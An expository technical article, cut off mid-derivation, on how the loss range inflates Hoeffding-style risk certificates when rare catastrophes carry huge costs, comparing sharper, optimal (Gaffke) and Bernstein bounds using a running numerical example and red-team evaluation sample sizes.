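# How the range of the loss limits generalization bounds, and what to do when catastrophes carry huge costs

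## Losses, samples and what a risk certificate promises

A concentration inequality limits how far the average of many independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, and it requires little knowledge of their distribution. Machine learning researchers use these inequalities to turn test results into a guarantee about unseen cases, called a generalization bound. These bounds work well when all mistakes are roughly equally serious, but much less well when one kind of mistake is rare and ruinous, because the simplest of them grow in proportion to the largest possible loss, even if it has never occurred.

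### Loss, risk and the sample

A loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome of one case was, and people choose it to suit their purposes. Seldin (2026) illustrates the choice in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* with a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire costs 3,000,000, a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, and a correct prediction costs nothing. With the same alarm in a house worth 10,000,000, the loss for a missed fire would be larger.

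The *risk* of a system is its expected loss on a new case drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The *empirical risk* is its average loss on the sample. A tester can compute the empirical risk but wants to know the risk.

The spread of the loss also matters, and it can be measured in two ways. The *loss range* is the largest possible loss minus the smallest, and it follows from the definition of the loss, before any testing. The *variance* is the expected squared difference between the loss and the risk, and its square root is the standard deviation. Variance depends on how often each loss occurs, so a disaster that is assigned a large loss but never happens widens the range without adding to the variance.

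Independent sampling means that every case comes from the same distribution and that knowing some cases gives a tester no information about the rest. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. He notes that it holds only roughly in weather forecasting, where days far apart are close to independent but neighbouring days are not. The new cases must also resemble the old ones. In Seldin's example, a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do far worse on Twitter. A bound computed from newspaper text does not cover that. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, the main danger of statistical certificates is that people may treat them as unconditional safety claims when they rest on assumptions that the audit never tested.

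### What δ measures

A *certificate* is an upper bound on the risk, or on the rate of catastrophes, that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ. For the risk it often takes this form:

risk ≤ empirical risk + margin, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

The margin shrinks as the number of cases n grows, and it widens as δ gets smaller.

The probability in that statement is over the random draw of the sample. Suppose a thousand testers independently draw 100,000 cases each from the same distribution and compute a certificate for the same system at δ = 0.05. On average, at most fifty of them will report a bound below the true risk, and those testers cannot tell from their own data that their bound is too low. Because the true risk is a fixed number, Seldin recommends reading the inequality as a claim about the empirical risk, which with probability at least 1 − δ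 does not understate the true risk by more than the margin.

The tester chooses δ, so it is different from the catastrophe rate p, which depends on the system and the cases it meets. A system that ends in catastrophe once in a million cases and one that does so once in ten can both have a certificate at δ = 0.05. Lowering δ requires the tester to report a larger bound but makes neither system safer.

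Bounds can also fail as often as δ allows. Langford points out that the exact bound on an error rate fails in exactly a fraction δ of draws when the classifier's true error is large enough. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), the network's weights are random, so the bound can fail because of either the data or the sampled weights, and the two failure probabilities add up.

A lower certificate also does not identify the better system. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) notes that if one system has a certificate of 10 and another has one of 20, either may have the smaller true error. The gap between the certificates may come entirely from the sample sizes or from the method.

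### Fresh cases and reused cases

All of this assumes that the tester chose the system before seeing the sample. Seldin gives an example of what happens otherwise. A rule must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample contains n draws from 2n students. A lookup table built from the sample has an empirical risk of zero. But it can only guess for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its risk is at least 1/4.

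*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows where the usual argument fails. For any one model, samples that give an empirical risk far below its true risk are rare. But these samples may differ from model to model, so a training procedure that seeks low empirical risk could, whatever sample it receives, choose a model whose empirical risk on that sample is misleadingly low. A model chosen with the data therefore needs a *uniform bound*, which holds for every model in a class at once and so still applies after the choice, but has a wider margin.

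The penalty for a model's complexity can be large. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves bounds for language models that learn from automatic checks such as unit tests. To keep the margin small on the training data, Zhu, Alur and Kang have to compress what the model learned into very few bits. When they evaluate the model on separate cases that played no part in choosing it, the bound needs no penalty for complexity.

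A test set is no longer fresh once its results have influenced the choice or design of the system. A developer who dislikes one method's test result, trains a neural network instead and keeps the network because it scores better on the same test set has used that set for selection. Reusing test data is easy to excuse when a team finds a catastrophe among its test cases, patches the system and reruns the same cases until no catastrophes remain. The clean record then partly reflects the patching, so the simple certificate no longer applies.

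### The running example

An operator tests a system on n = 100,000 independent cases that nobody used to build or choose it. A catastrophe has a loss of M = 10,000, and every other case has a loss between 0 and 1. The test produces no catastrophes. The ordinary losses have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the operator sets δ = 0.05.

If catastrophes happen at rate p and ordinary losses average m, then

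risk = pM + (1 − p)m.

Combining both kinds of harm into a single expected loss makes sense because it lets an operator choose between a system that makes more small errors and one that has more catastrophes. Two separate figures would not settle that choice. At M = 10,000, cutting the catastrophe rate by one in a million is worth about 0.01 of average ordinary loss, so the operator can work out how much everyday performance to give up for it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls in place, and the average severity of that harm, measured in currency where the harm has a price.

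The objection is that somebody has to choose a value for M, and the decision can depend on that choice. The same difficulty arises in the fire alarm example, but a house has a market value and many catastrophes do not. There is also a statistical drawback, which appears when we ask what we can rule out from the clean record. In the table, the ordinary losses have an assumed true mean of 0.05.

| Catastrophe rate p | Risk | Standard deviation of the loss | Chance of no catastrophe in 100,000 cases |
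|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 32 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.05 | 100 | 0.005% |

If one case in 100,000 is a catastrophe, catastrophes triple the risk, but more than a third of the time the test includes none and the system passes. Nothing in the sample then reveals the problem, because the measured standard deviation is about 0.2 while the true one is about 160 times larger. If one case in 10,000 were a catastrophe, the test would almost certainly detect the problem.

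Real tests are often much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) runs the same calculation for published sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful outputs. A model that gives a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts.

### Why rescaling the loss does not help

The simplest certificate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and its margin is proportional to the range of the loss. If the range is 10,000, dividing every loss by 10,000 reduces both the range and the loss from a catastrophe to 1. The margin becomes 10,000 times smaller, but so does the risk, so the certificate is no more informative.

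Everything else has shrunk as well. Ordinary losses now lie between 0 and 0.0001. Suppose the operator was willing to deploy at any risk up to 1. On the new scale that tolerance is 0.0001, since for any tolerance τ

risk ≤ τ exactly when risk/M ≤ τ/M.

Rescaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the margin from 10 to 0.001, but the tolerance shrinks by the same factor, so the margin is still ten times the tolerance. Subtracting a constant from every loss doesn't help either, because the tolerance moves by the same constant.

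After rescaling the loss, it is easy to pick a tolerance that looks strict on the new scale but is too loose. A limit of 0.01, multiplied back by 10,000, permits a risk of 100, which is roughly one catastrophe in every hundred cases. The problem is hard because of the ratio between the loss range and the original tolerance, here 10,000 to 1, and changing units doesn't change that ratio.

### Two senses of "vacuous"

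A certificate can be valid and still useless. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*, but they do not all use the word in the same way.

In the strict sense, a bound is vacuous when it exceeds the largest possible loss, since it is then known to be true before any testing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of an upper limit above 100% on a classifier's error. Nagarajan describes a classical bound that limits the gap between test error and training error to the order of √(parameters/training cases). Modern networks have more parameters than training cases, so for them the bound adds nothing to the fact that the gap cannot exceed 1.

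In the looser sense, a bound is vacuous if it is true but too large to inform the decision at hand. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the loss from random guessing as the threshold. For the language model GPT-2 Small, guessing uniformly among the possible next tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. With 32,000 calibration samples, the bound on the model's loss was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. With 200,000 samples, it fell to 14.84 bits, slightly better than guessing.

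When a catastrophe is assigned a large loss, the looser sense of "vacuous" matters more. In the running example, a certificate of 50 would be far from strictly vacuous, since the largest possible loss is 10,000, but it would not help an operator with a tolerance of 1. Bounds that are tight when the range is small can also be too wide when it is large. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues come within 6 to 11% of their models' measured accuracy, which is impressive for models with billions of parameters, but accuracy has a range of 1. Their margin is proportional to the reward range, so a range of 10,000 would make it 10,000 times wider.

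A larger sample narrows any of these margins, but the certificate can guide a decision only once n is large enough. For the red-team prompts, bringing that 73.1% below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. The operator with 100,000 clean cases has far more data but a much harder target. Whether those cases are enough to certify a risk below 1 depends partly on how rare catastrophes are and on which bound the operator uses.

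## How the Hoeffding bound grows with the loss range

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality behind the simplest certificate in 1963. If independent losses all lie between a and b, then

risk ≤ empirical risk + (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the running example b − a = 10,000, so the margin is 38.7, even though no case in the test had a loss above 1. The proof is short, and the range appears in only one step.

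### The derivation

The certificate fails when the average loss on the sample is too far below the risk. Let Dᵢ be the risk minus the loss on case i. Each Dᵢ has an expected value of zero and lies in an interval of length b − a. We need to bound the probability that the average of the Dᵢ reaches some margin ε.

Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, gives the proof in full. It starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative, with expected value m, reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. The sum of the Dᵢ can be negative, so Chernoff's method applies Markov's inequality to its exponential instead. For any t > 0,

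P(average of Dᵢ ≥ ε) = P(exp(tΣDᵢ) ≥ exp(tnε)) ≤ exp(−tnε) · E[exp(tΣDᵢ)],

where E stands for expected value. The exponential also turns a sum over cases into a product, which makes it possible to treat the cases one at a time.

For a single case, Hoeffding's lemma states that

E[exp(tD)] ≤ exp(t²(b − a)²/8).

The proof uses the fact that an exponential curve bends upwards, so between two points it lies below the straight line that joins them. Moving all the probability to the two ends of the interval, while keeping the mean at zero, therefore cannot lower the expected value on the left, so it is enough to prove the bound for a variable that takes only the values a and b. With x = t(b − a), the logarithm of this variable's expected value on the left is a function of x whose value and slope are both zero at x = 0. Its second derivative is a product of two positive numbers that add up to 1,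 so it never exceeds 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the logarithm is at most x²/8.

*Lecture notes* (2020), a text on approximating kernel functions, gives another derivation, which explains the 8. In this derivation, the second derivative with respect to t is the variance of a reweighted version of D that gives larger values more probability. The reweighted variable still lies in the same interval of length b − a, so its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Taylor's theorem gives the remaining factor of 1/2.

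Because the cases are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Multiplying n copies of the lemma's limit gives exp(nt²(b − a)²/8). Seldin warns that without independence, the conclusion can fail as well as the proof. For example, if a single random event determined the loss on every case, the tester would learn no more from the average of 100,000 losses than from one loss.

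Putting the pieces together,

P(average of Dᵢ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tnε + nt²(b − a)²/8).

This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right side. The exponent is quadratic in t and smallest at t = 4ε/(b − a)², where the bound becomes exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin.

### Where the range enters

The range enters the bound only through Hoeffding's lemma. When t is small, as it is in the running example, the logarithm of E[exp(tD)] is close to t²/2 times the variance of the loss. The lemma replaces that variance with (b − a)²/4, which the variance equals only if half the probability is at each end of the interval.

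In the running example, the lemma uses the variance of a system that ends in catastrophe in half of all cases and has zero loss in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 5,000. For a system with one catastrophe in 10,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 100, so the lemma overstates the variance roughly 2,500 times. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) describes this as a drawback of the inequality's generality, since a small variance ought to give a better bound but the variance does not appear in the formula. The average loss does not affect the margin either. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) points out that the lemma gives the same limit wherever the mean lies between the two ends of the range.

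A margin of 38.7 corresponds to one catastrophe in about 258 cases. At that rate the operator would expect 387 catastrophes in the test, and the chance of seeing none would be below 10⁻¹⁶⁸. The bound does not rule out this rate, even though the clean record practically does.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a maximum loss that the tester knows in advance, so the largest loss in the sample cannot serve as b. In the running example, using it would shrink the margin to 0.0039 and give a supposed certificate of 0.054. But if one case in 100,000 is catastrophic, that figure is below the true risk in every sample without a catastrophe, so this method would be wrong at least 37% of the time instead of 5%.

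Student's t-test fails in the same way here. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* to check whether a language model's expected cost, as scored by a learned model of harmfulness, stays below a limit. The t-test doesn't need the range of the cost, because its margin depends on the sample's standard deviation. They note that it is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation when the sample is large enough. That may well be true for ordinary costs, but it is not true when only one catastrophe is expected in the whole test, even at n = 100,000. If the sample contained no catastrophe, the t-test would give an upper limit of about 0.051, which is again too low. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version of their test based on Hoeffding's inequality,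 which avoids the approximation but requires a bounded cost.

### How many cases the bound needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of cases needed for a margin of ε:

n = (b − a)² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

The number of cases needed grows with the square of the range. The table uses δ = 0.05, an empirical risk of 0.05, and ordinary losses between 0 and 1 throughout.

| Catastrophe cost M | Margin at n = 100,000 | Certificate at n = 100,000 | Cases needed for a margin of 0.1 |
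|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.054 | 150 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 15 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 3,870 | 3,870 | 150 trillion |

An operator who ran 100,000 cases a day would need about 410 years to reach 15 billion cases. Certifying a risk below 1 is easier because it allows a margin of 0.95, but it still takes 166 million cases.

Increasing the confidence level has less effect on the required sample size than widening the loss range. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the required n by only 4.6, the same effect as raising M from 10,000 to about 21,500. The increase is this small because Hoeffding's proof uses exponentials. Chebyshev's inequality, which applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation, requires a sample size proportional to 1/δ. With the same worst-case variance and δ = 0.000001, its margin in the running example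 would be about 15,800, more than the largest possible loss, while Hoeffding's would be 83.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the sample-size formula to plan tests of systems subject to random disturbances. The method fits a certificate function to one set of samples, then checks it on a fresh set of disturbances. The number of fresh disturbances required grows with the square of the function's upper limit, so a limit ten times higher requires a hundred times as many disturbances for the same margin.

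### A recent use for policy returns

In reinforcement learning the quantity of interest is often a return, the total reward that a policy collects in one episode. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, certify policies that must handle many tasks. For each sampled task they run the policy m times and compute a lower limit on its expected return. With Hoeffding's inequality that limit is

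average return − (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/(2m)),

where β is the failure probability for one task. A return is good and a loss is bad, so here the margin comes off the average.

In two of their test environments, simulated robots called Cheetah and Walker, an episode has 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so returns lie between 0 and 1,000. With their β of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 215 points from the average return after 100 runs and 68 points after 1,000 runs. These deductions are large, but the bound is still useful because good policies earn returns of the same order as the range. In the running example, by contrast, the average loss is 0.05 on a range of 10,000.

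Schnitzer and colleagues found that a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality beat Hoeffding's inequality throughout their comparison on these two robots. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the whole distribution of returns can differ from the sampled one. To get a lower limit on the mean, the method replaces a share of the highest returns, about 7% after 1,000 runs, with the lowest possible return. If even the best sampled return is well below 1,000, this lowers the estimated mean by less than the 68 points that Hoeffding's inequality subtracts.

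This advantage disappears for rare catastrophes. An upper limit on risk requires the mirror image of that calculation, so in the running example the tester would have to replace the lowest 430 of the 100,000 losses with 10,000. This adds about 43 to the average, slightly more than Hoeffding's margin of 38.7. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz method uses the shape of the sample, but it still allows the worst possible loss a probability of 0.43%, which is far too much when M = 10,000.

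### The sharper form in Hoeffding's paper

Hoeffding's 1963 paper, *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, states the range-based bound with separate end points for each case, so the squared range in the usual formula becomes the average of the squared ranges. This can help an operator who knows that most cases cannot end in catastrophe. Suppose catastrophes are possible only when the system controls machinery, which happens in 1% of deployment cases, and the operator draws exactly 1,000 such cases and 99,000 others. The margin then falls from 38.7 to 3.9. But the operator has to be certain that none of the 99,000 can end in catastrophe, because the proof assumes their losses have a range of 1.

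The same paper has a sharper inequality that uses the mean as well as the range. It applies to losses between 0 and 1, so divide every loss by M and let q be the risk on that scale. The probability that the sample average is at or below q − ε is at most

exp(−n · kl(q − ε ‖ q)), where kl(x ‖ q) = x ln(x/q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q)).

The function kl is the relative entropy between two coins, one that lands heads with probability x and one with probability q. It measures how unlikely the second coin is to produce results typical of the first. Hoeffding also derived simpler bounds from this one, including exp(−nε²/(2q(1 − q))) for q up to 1/2. The term q(1 − q) is the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have when its mean is q. Replacing it with 1/4, its value at q = 1/2, gives the familiar range-based form, exp(−2nε²). When q is 0.0001, that replacement makes the exponent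 2,500 times smaller.

To turn the sharper form into a certificate, the tester finds the largest q that satisfies n · kl(q̂ ‖ q) ≤ ln(1/δ), where q̂ is the empirical risk divided by M. If the true risk divided by M were larger than this q, an average as low as q̂ would have a probability below δ. In the running example, q̂ = 0.000005 and the largest q is about 0.000046. Multiplying this q by M = 10,000 gives a certified risk of at most 0.46.

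The same test, with the same assumptions and the same δ, therefore gives a certificate of either 38.8 or 0.46. An operator with a tolerance of 1 would reject the system on the range-based bound but could accept it on the sharper one. The improvement comes from using the mean, not from dividing by M. If the average loss is close to the bottom of the range, only a small share of cases can be at the top, so the variance must be much smaller than that of a loss equally likely to be 0 or 10,000.

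Researchers have nevertheless extended the range-based form more often than a third theorem in Hoeffding's paper, which uses the variance. McDiarmid's inequality, for example, extends the range-based form from averages to other functions of a sample. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, suggests that researchers have favored this form because it is simpler and needs only rough measures of size. Bentkus also shows that the sharper form is the best possible among bounds that are a product of one factor per case. Nobody improved on it until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added a missing factor. Even for the fair coin, where the range-based form is at its best, a normal approximation gives a margin of 26 instead of 38.7. The exponential argument therefore makes the margin about 1.5 times as large, and the rest of the excess comes from assuming the worst-case variance.

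The sharper form still depends on M. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000, the certificate from the same clean test rises from 0.46 to about 30. Beyond that point it grows almost in proportion to M, because the rescaled losses already average so close to zero that the largest q hardly changes.

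## The smallest bound any method can give after a test with no catastrophe

Hoeffding's sharper form cut the certificate in the running example from 38.8 to 0.46. A better inequality can lower it a little further, but no method valid for every distribution on the same range can go much lower. The proof compares two systems and needs no concentration inequality.

### Two systems with the same clean record

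The first system never causes a catastrophe and, for simplicity, has a loss of 0 in every case. The second is identical except that each case ends in catastrophe with probability q, so its risk is qM. The probability that it gets through n test cases without a catastrophe is (1 − q)ⁿ. When that happens, its record is n zeros, the same as the first system's, so a method has to report the same bound B for both.

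Suppose B is less than qM. Then the bound is wrong every time the second system has a clean test, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A valid method may be wrong with probability at most δ. So for every q with (1 − q)ⁿ > δ, B must be at least qM. These rates go up to 1 − δ^(1/n), which gives

B ≥ M(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ M ln(1/δ)/n.

The right side is the *zero-catastrophe limit*. In the running example it is 0.30, the risk of a system that has a catastrophe in about one of every 33,000 cases and gets through the test without one 5% of the time.

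The argument assumes that a method always reports the same bound for the same record. Otherwise, a tester could ignore the data and report 0 with probability 5% and 10,000 the rest of the time. This method is valid at δ = 0.05 because it can be wrong only when it reports 0. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma that limits randomized methods like this one. On the all-zero record, they can report less than qM with probability at most δ/(1 − q)ⁿ, which is 14% for q = 1 in 100,000.

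Variation in ordinary losses has a similar effect. It lets the report differ from one clean test to the next, so a valid method can sometimes report a low risk by luck, but not routinely. For example, if a perfectly safe system has ordinary losses with a mean of 0.05, a valid method can report a risk below 0.15 in at most 14% of its tests.

### Growth with M instead of M²

To get a margin of ε from a test with no catastrophe, the best possible method needs about M ln(1/δ)/ε cases. Hoeffding's range-based bound needs M² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), which is M/(2ε) times as many. With M = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that factor is 50,000.

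| Catastrophe cost M | Zero-catastrophe limit at n = 100,000 | Clean cases needed for a margin of 0.1, at best | Cases needed with Hoeffding's range-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 300,000 | 15 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 30 million | 150 trillion |

At 100,000 cases a day, the two sample sizes in the middle row would take three days and 410 years to collect. With any method, the required number of cases grows at least in proportion to M. If a catastrophe causes ten times the loss, the operator can tolerate only a tenth of the catastrophe rate, and ruling out anything higher takes ten times as many cases without a catastrophe.

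For an operator with a tolerance of 1 and ordinary losses averaging 0.05, about 32,000 clean cases could be enough, so the test of 100,000 is comfortably large. Public red-team sets are too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harm, and none in 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%, or one in 701. If each harmful output had a loss of 10,000, the 2,100-prompt result would still allow a risk of 14. No reanalysis of the same clean record could bring that upper bound below 1 without further assumptions.

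Many current certificates still depend on M², though this is avoidable. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) presents bounds from three frameworks for certifying trained neural networks. In each, the margin is the loss range multiplied by a square root that shrinks as n grows, as in Hoeffding's range-based bound.

### A method that reaches the limit

Norbert Gaffke proposed a suitable method in 2005, but its validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. To get an upper bound on risk, the tester adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, M, to the n real ones. The tester then gives the n + 1 cases random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. The bound is the value that the weighted average stays below with probability 1 − δ.

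When every recorded loss is zero, the weighted average in Gaffke's method is M times the weight of the imaginary case. That weight exceeds w with probability (1 − w)ⁿ, the same expression as in the two-system argument. Setting this probability equal to δ gives w = 1 − δ^(1/n), so the method's bound is M(1 − δ^(1/n)), which is exactly the smallest bound any method can give.

In the running example, the ordinary losses add their own average, so the certificate is about 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and the rest of the original 38.8 was avoidable. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond, however large n is. The algorithm requires losses that take a finite number of known values, but a tester can meet this requirement by rounding each ordinary loss up to the next point on a fine grid.

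Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, explain why bounds differ so much. They study lower bounds on a mean, but the same argument in reverse gives upper bounds on risk. Given a ranking of all possible samples from best to worst, the bound is the highest risk among all distributions for which the probability of drawing a sample ranked no worse than the observed one exceeds δ. No valid bound that uses the same ranking can be lower. Hoeffding's certificate, which ranks samples by their average, is a loose solution to this optimization problem. When every observed loss is zero, the worst distributions put all their nonzero losses at M, and the exact solution is again the zero-catastrophe limit.

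*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that Gaffke's bound is the best possible for its own ranking of samples. Ming and colleagues construct a valid interval that is never longer than Gaffke's and sometimes shorter. The two results are compatible because the new interval ranks samples differently. It can't do better when every recorded loss is zero, because the two-system argument rules out any improvement in that case.

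### Methods that report less

Some popular methods give smaller upper limits after a clean test, but those limits can't be relied on. The bootstrap estimates how much an average varies by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed one. If every observed loss is 0, every redrawn loss is also 0, and so is the upper limit. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) uses this to show that the bootstrap has no guaranteed coverage at all. For example, a system with one catastrophe in ten million cases has a 99% chance of getting through a test of 100,000 cases without one, and whenever it does, the limit of 0 is wrong. As the catastrophe rate approaches 0, the probability of this error approaches 1. Intervals from the normal approximation fail for the same reason.

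A Bayesian calculation can also go below the limit. With Jeffreys' prior, a common default that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate after the operator's test is 1.9 in 100,000. Multiplying by M gives a bound of 0.19 instead of 0.30. But a system with a catastrophe rate just above that rate passes the test without a catastrophe about 15% of the time, so the bound can fail three times as often as δ allows. An operator with good reasons for the prior may accept this, but the prior is then an extra assumption, and the certificate is no longer distribution-free.

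Abraham calculated how often several intervals contain the true mean when losses are 0, ½ or 1, using 3,321 distributions. With 30 cases, the 95% interval based on Student's t contained the true mean only 31% of the time under the worst distribution.

Romano and Wolf also prove that, with enough data, an interval can be valid for every distribution on a known range and still be about as narrow as the normal approximation, so they call the extra width negligible. In the running example, however, if the system is in fact free of catastrophes, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.001 at n = 100,000, about 300 times smaller than the zero-catastrophe limit. The limit shrinks faster than this margin as n grows, but it takes around 8 billion cases for the two to become equal.

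### Getting below the limit with outside knowledge

The limit applies to methods that assume only independent cases and a known range, and even knowing the range requires substantial outside knowledge. For a fixed number of clean cases, M(1 − δ^(1/n)) grows in proportion to M, so a tester who cannot name a largest loss cannot give a finite bound that is valid for every distribution. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the classical version of this result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, attribute it to the fact that a tiny probability of a very distant value can change the mean greatly while hardly affecting a finite sample.

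A stronger assumption can give a much smaller bound. Suppose the operator assumes that the variance of the total loss is at most 100 (a standard deviation of at most 10). Catastrophes alone contribute at least p(1 − p)(M − 1)² to the variance, because ordinary losses never exceed 1. With M = 10,000, p is therefore at most about one in a million, so the expected loss from catastrophes, pM, is at most about 0.01.

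That figure is 30 times lower than the zero-catastrophe limit, and the operator can calculate it from the variance assumption alone, before running any tests. In general, a variance limit V implies an expected catastrophe cost of at most about V/M. With V fixed, the bound falls as M rises, because a more costly catastrophe must be rarer to keep the variance within the limit.

The operator can't justify the assumption from the test alone. The clean record is consistent with catastrophe rates of up to 3 in 100,000, and at that rate the variance is about 3,000. Using V = 3,000 gives V/M = 0.30, which is the zero-catastrophe limit again. Justifying a smaller V requires other evidence, such as the physics of the system or a much larger body of past cases. Zhu and Duchi point out that credible limits on the variance may be unavailable for skewed data such as insurance losses and medical expenditures,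 and catastrophe losses are skewed in the same way.

Knowing how catastrophes arise can help just as much. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail, and the operator tests each safeguard separately on 50,000 cases without a failure. If each test gets half of δ, each failure rate is at most 7.4 in 100,000. If the safeguards fail independently, the two rates multiply, and the expected catastrophe cost is below 0.0001. Nearly all of this improvement comes from assuming independence, which the separate tests do not check. The calculation would be invalid if a single event could disable both safeguards.

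### A lower bound for learning with unequal costs

The same reasoning gives a limit on how quickly a program can learn to avoid rare mistakes that cause large losses. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies programs that use machine-learned predictions to speed up hard optimization problems. One is Set Cover, the problem of finding the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element of a list. A predictor scores the sets. The program buys every set whose score reaches a threshold, without checking the choice, and then covers the remaining elements by repeatedly buying the set with the lowest cost per new element. The loss is the total cost divided by the lowest possible cost. If the most expensive set costs at most R times as much as the cheapest, the largest loss is of order R, so the cost spread R takes the place of M.

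Without a limit on R, no number of training problems guarantees that the average loss will be close to the expected loss for every distribution. For a sample of N problems, Li and Hai use a distribution that gives a ruinous problem with probability 1/(10N) and a harmless one otherwise. At least 90% of samples do not contain the ruinous problem, but its loss can be large enough to dominate the expected loss.

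When R is limited, Li and Hai ask how many training problems the program needs to find, with probability at least 3/4, a threshold whose expected loss is within ε of the best. In their example, a low threshold has a loss of 1 on a common problem and R on a rare one, while a high threshold has a loss of 7/6 on the common problem and 1 on the rare one. The two thresholds are equally good if the rare problem has probability 1/(6R − 5). Li and Hai compare two distributions, one where the rare problem is slightly more likely than this and one where it is slightly less likely. The best threshold differs between them, and the program can tell them apart only by counting rare problems. This takes at least R/(3,456ε²) training problems, or about 29,000 for R = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

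The lower bound has ε² where the zero-catastrophe limit has ε, because it applies to a harder task. In the lower bound's construction, rare problems contribute about 1/6 to the low threshold's expected loss however large R is, and the program has to measure that contribution to within ε. After a test with no catastrophe, an operator only has to show that catastrophes contribute less than ε.

The standard upper bound on the number of training problems grows as R²/ε², a factor of R more, and Li and Hai leave open whether it is tight. There is some reason to expect that it is not. A threshold above every score buys nothing in advance, and the gap-filling method's loss then does not depend on R. The best threshold can do no worse on average, so its expected loss is modest, which limits the variance of its loss to order R instead of R².

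Li and Hai avoid the dependence on R by changing the program. Their version checks each prediction before using it and falls back on a classical algorithm when the check fails, which caps the loss at a constant independent of R. In an experiment with increasing cost spreads, the unchecked program's loss reached 172.8, while the checked program's loss stayed at 1.0. They also show that a simpler safeguard, which runs the classical algorithm as well and keeps the lower-cost solution, gives a similar cap.

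An operator may be able to lower M in a similar way. A safeguard that capped the loss from any catastrophe at 1,000 would reduce the zero-catastrophe limit from 0.30 to 0.03 with no further testing. But it would have to work every time, because if it can fail, the largest possible loss is still 10,000.

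## Using the variance: Bernstein and empirical Bernstein bounds

Hoeffding's range-based bound is wide because it assumes the worst-case variance. Bernstein's inequality uses the true variance, and an *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the sample variance plus a correction. After a clean test of 100,000 cases, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.86, compared with 38.7 for Hoeffding's.

### Bernstein's inequality and its two terms

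Let V be the variance of the loss and R the loss range. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ empirical risk + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + R ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The proof differs from Hoeffding's only in how it treats a single case. Let D again be the risk minus the loss on one case. Seldin expands the exponential as exp(tD) = 1 + tD + (tD)²/2 + (tD)³/6 + … and takes expected values. The term tD averages to zero, and the squared term averages to t²V/2. When D is positive, each later term is at most tR/3 times the one before it, so a geometric series limits their sum. When D is negative, the exponential is smaller than its first three terms, and the later ones can only help. The result is

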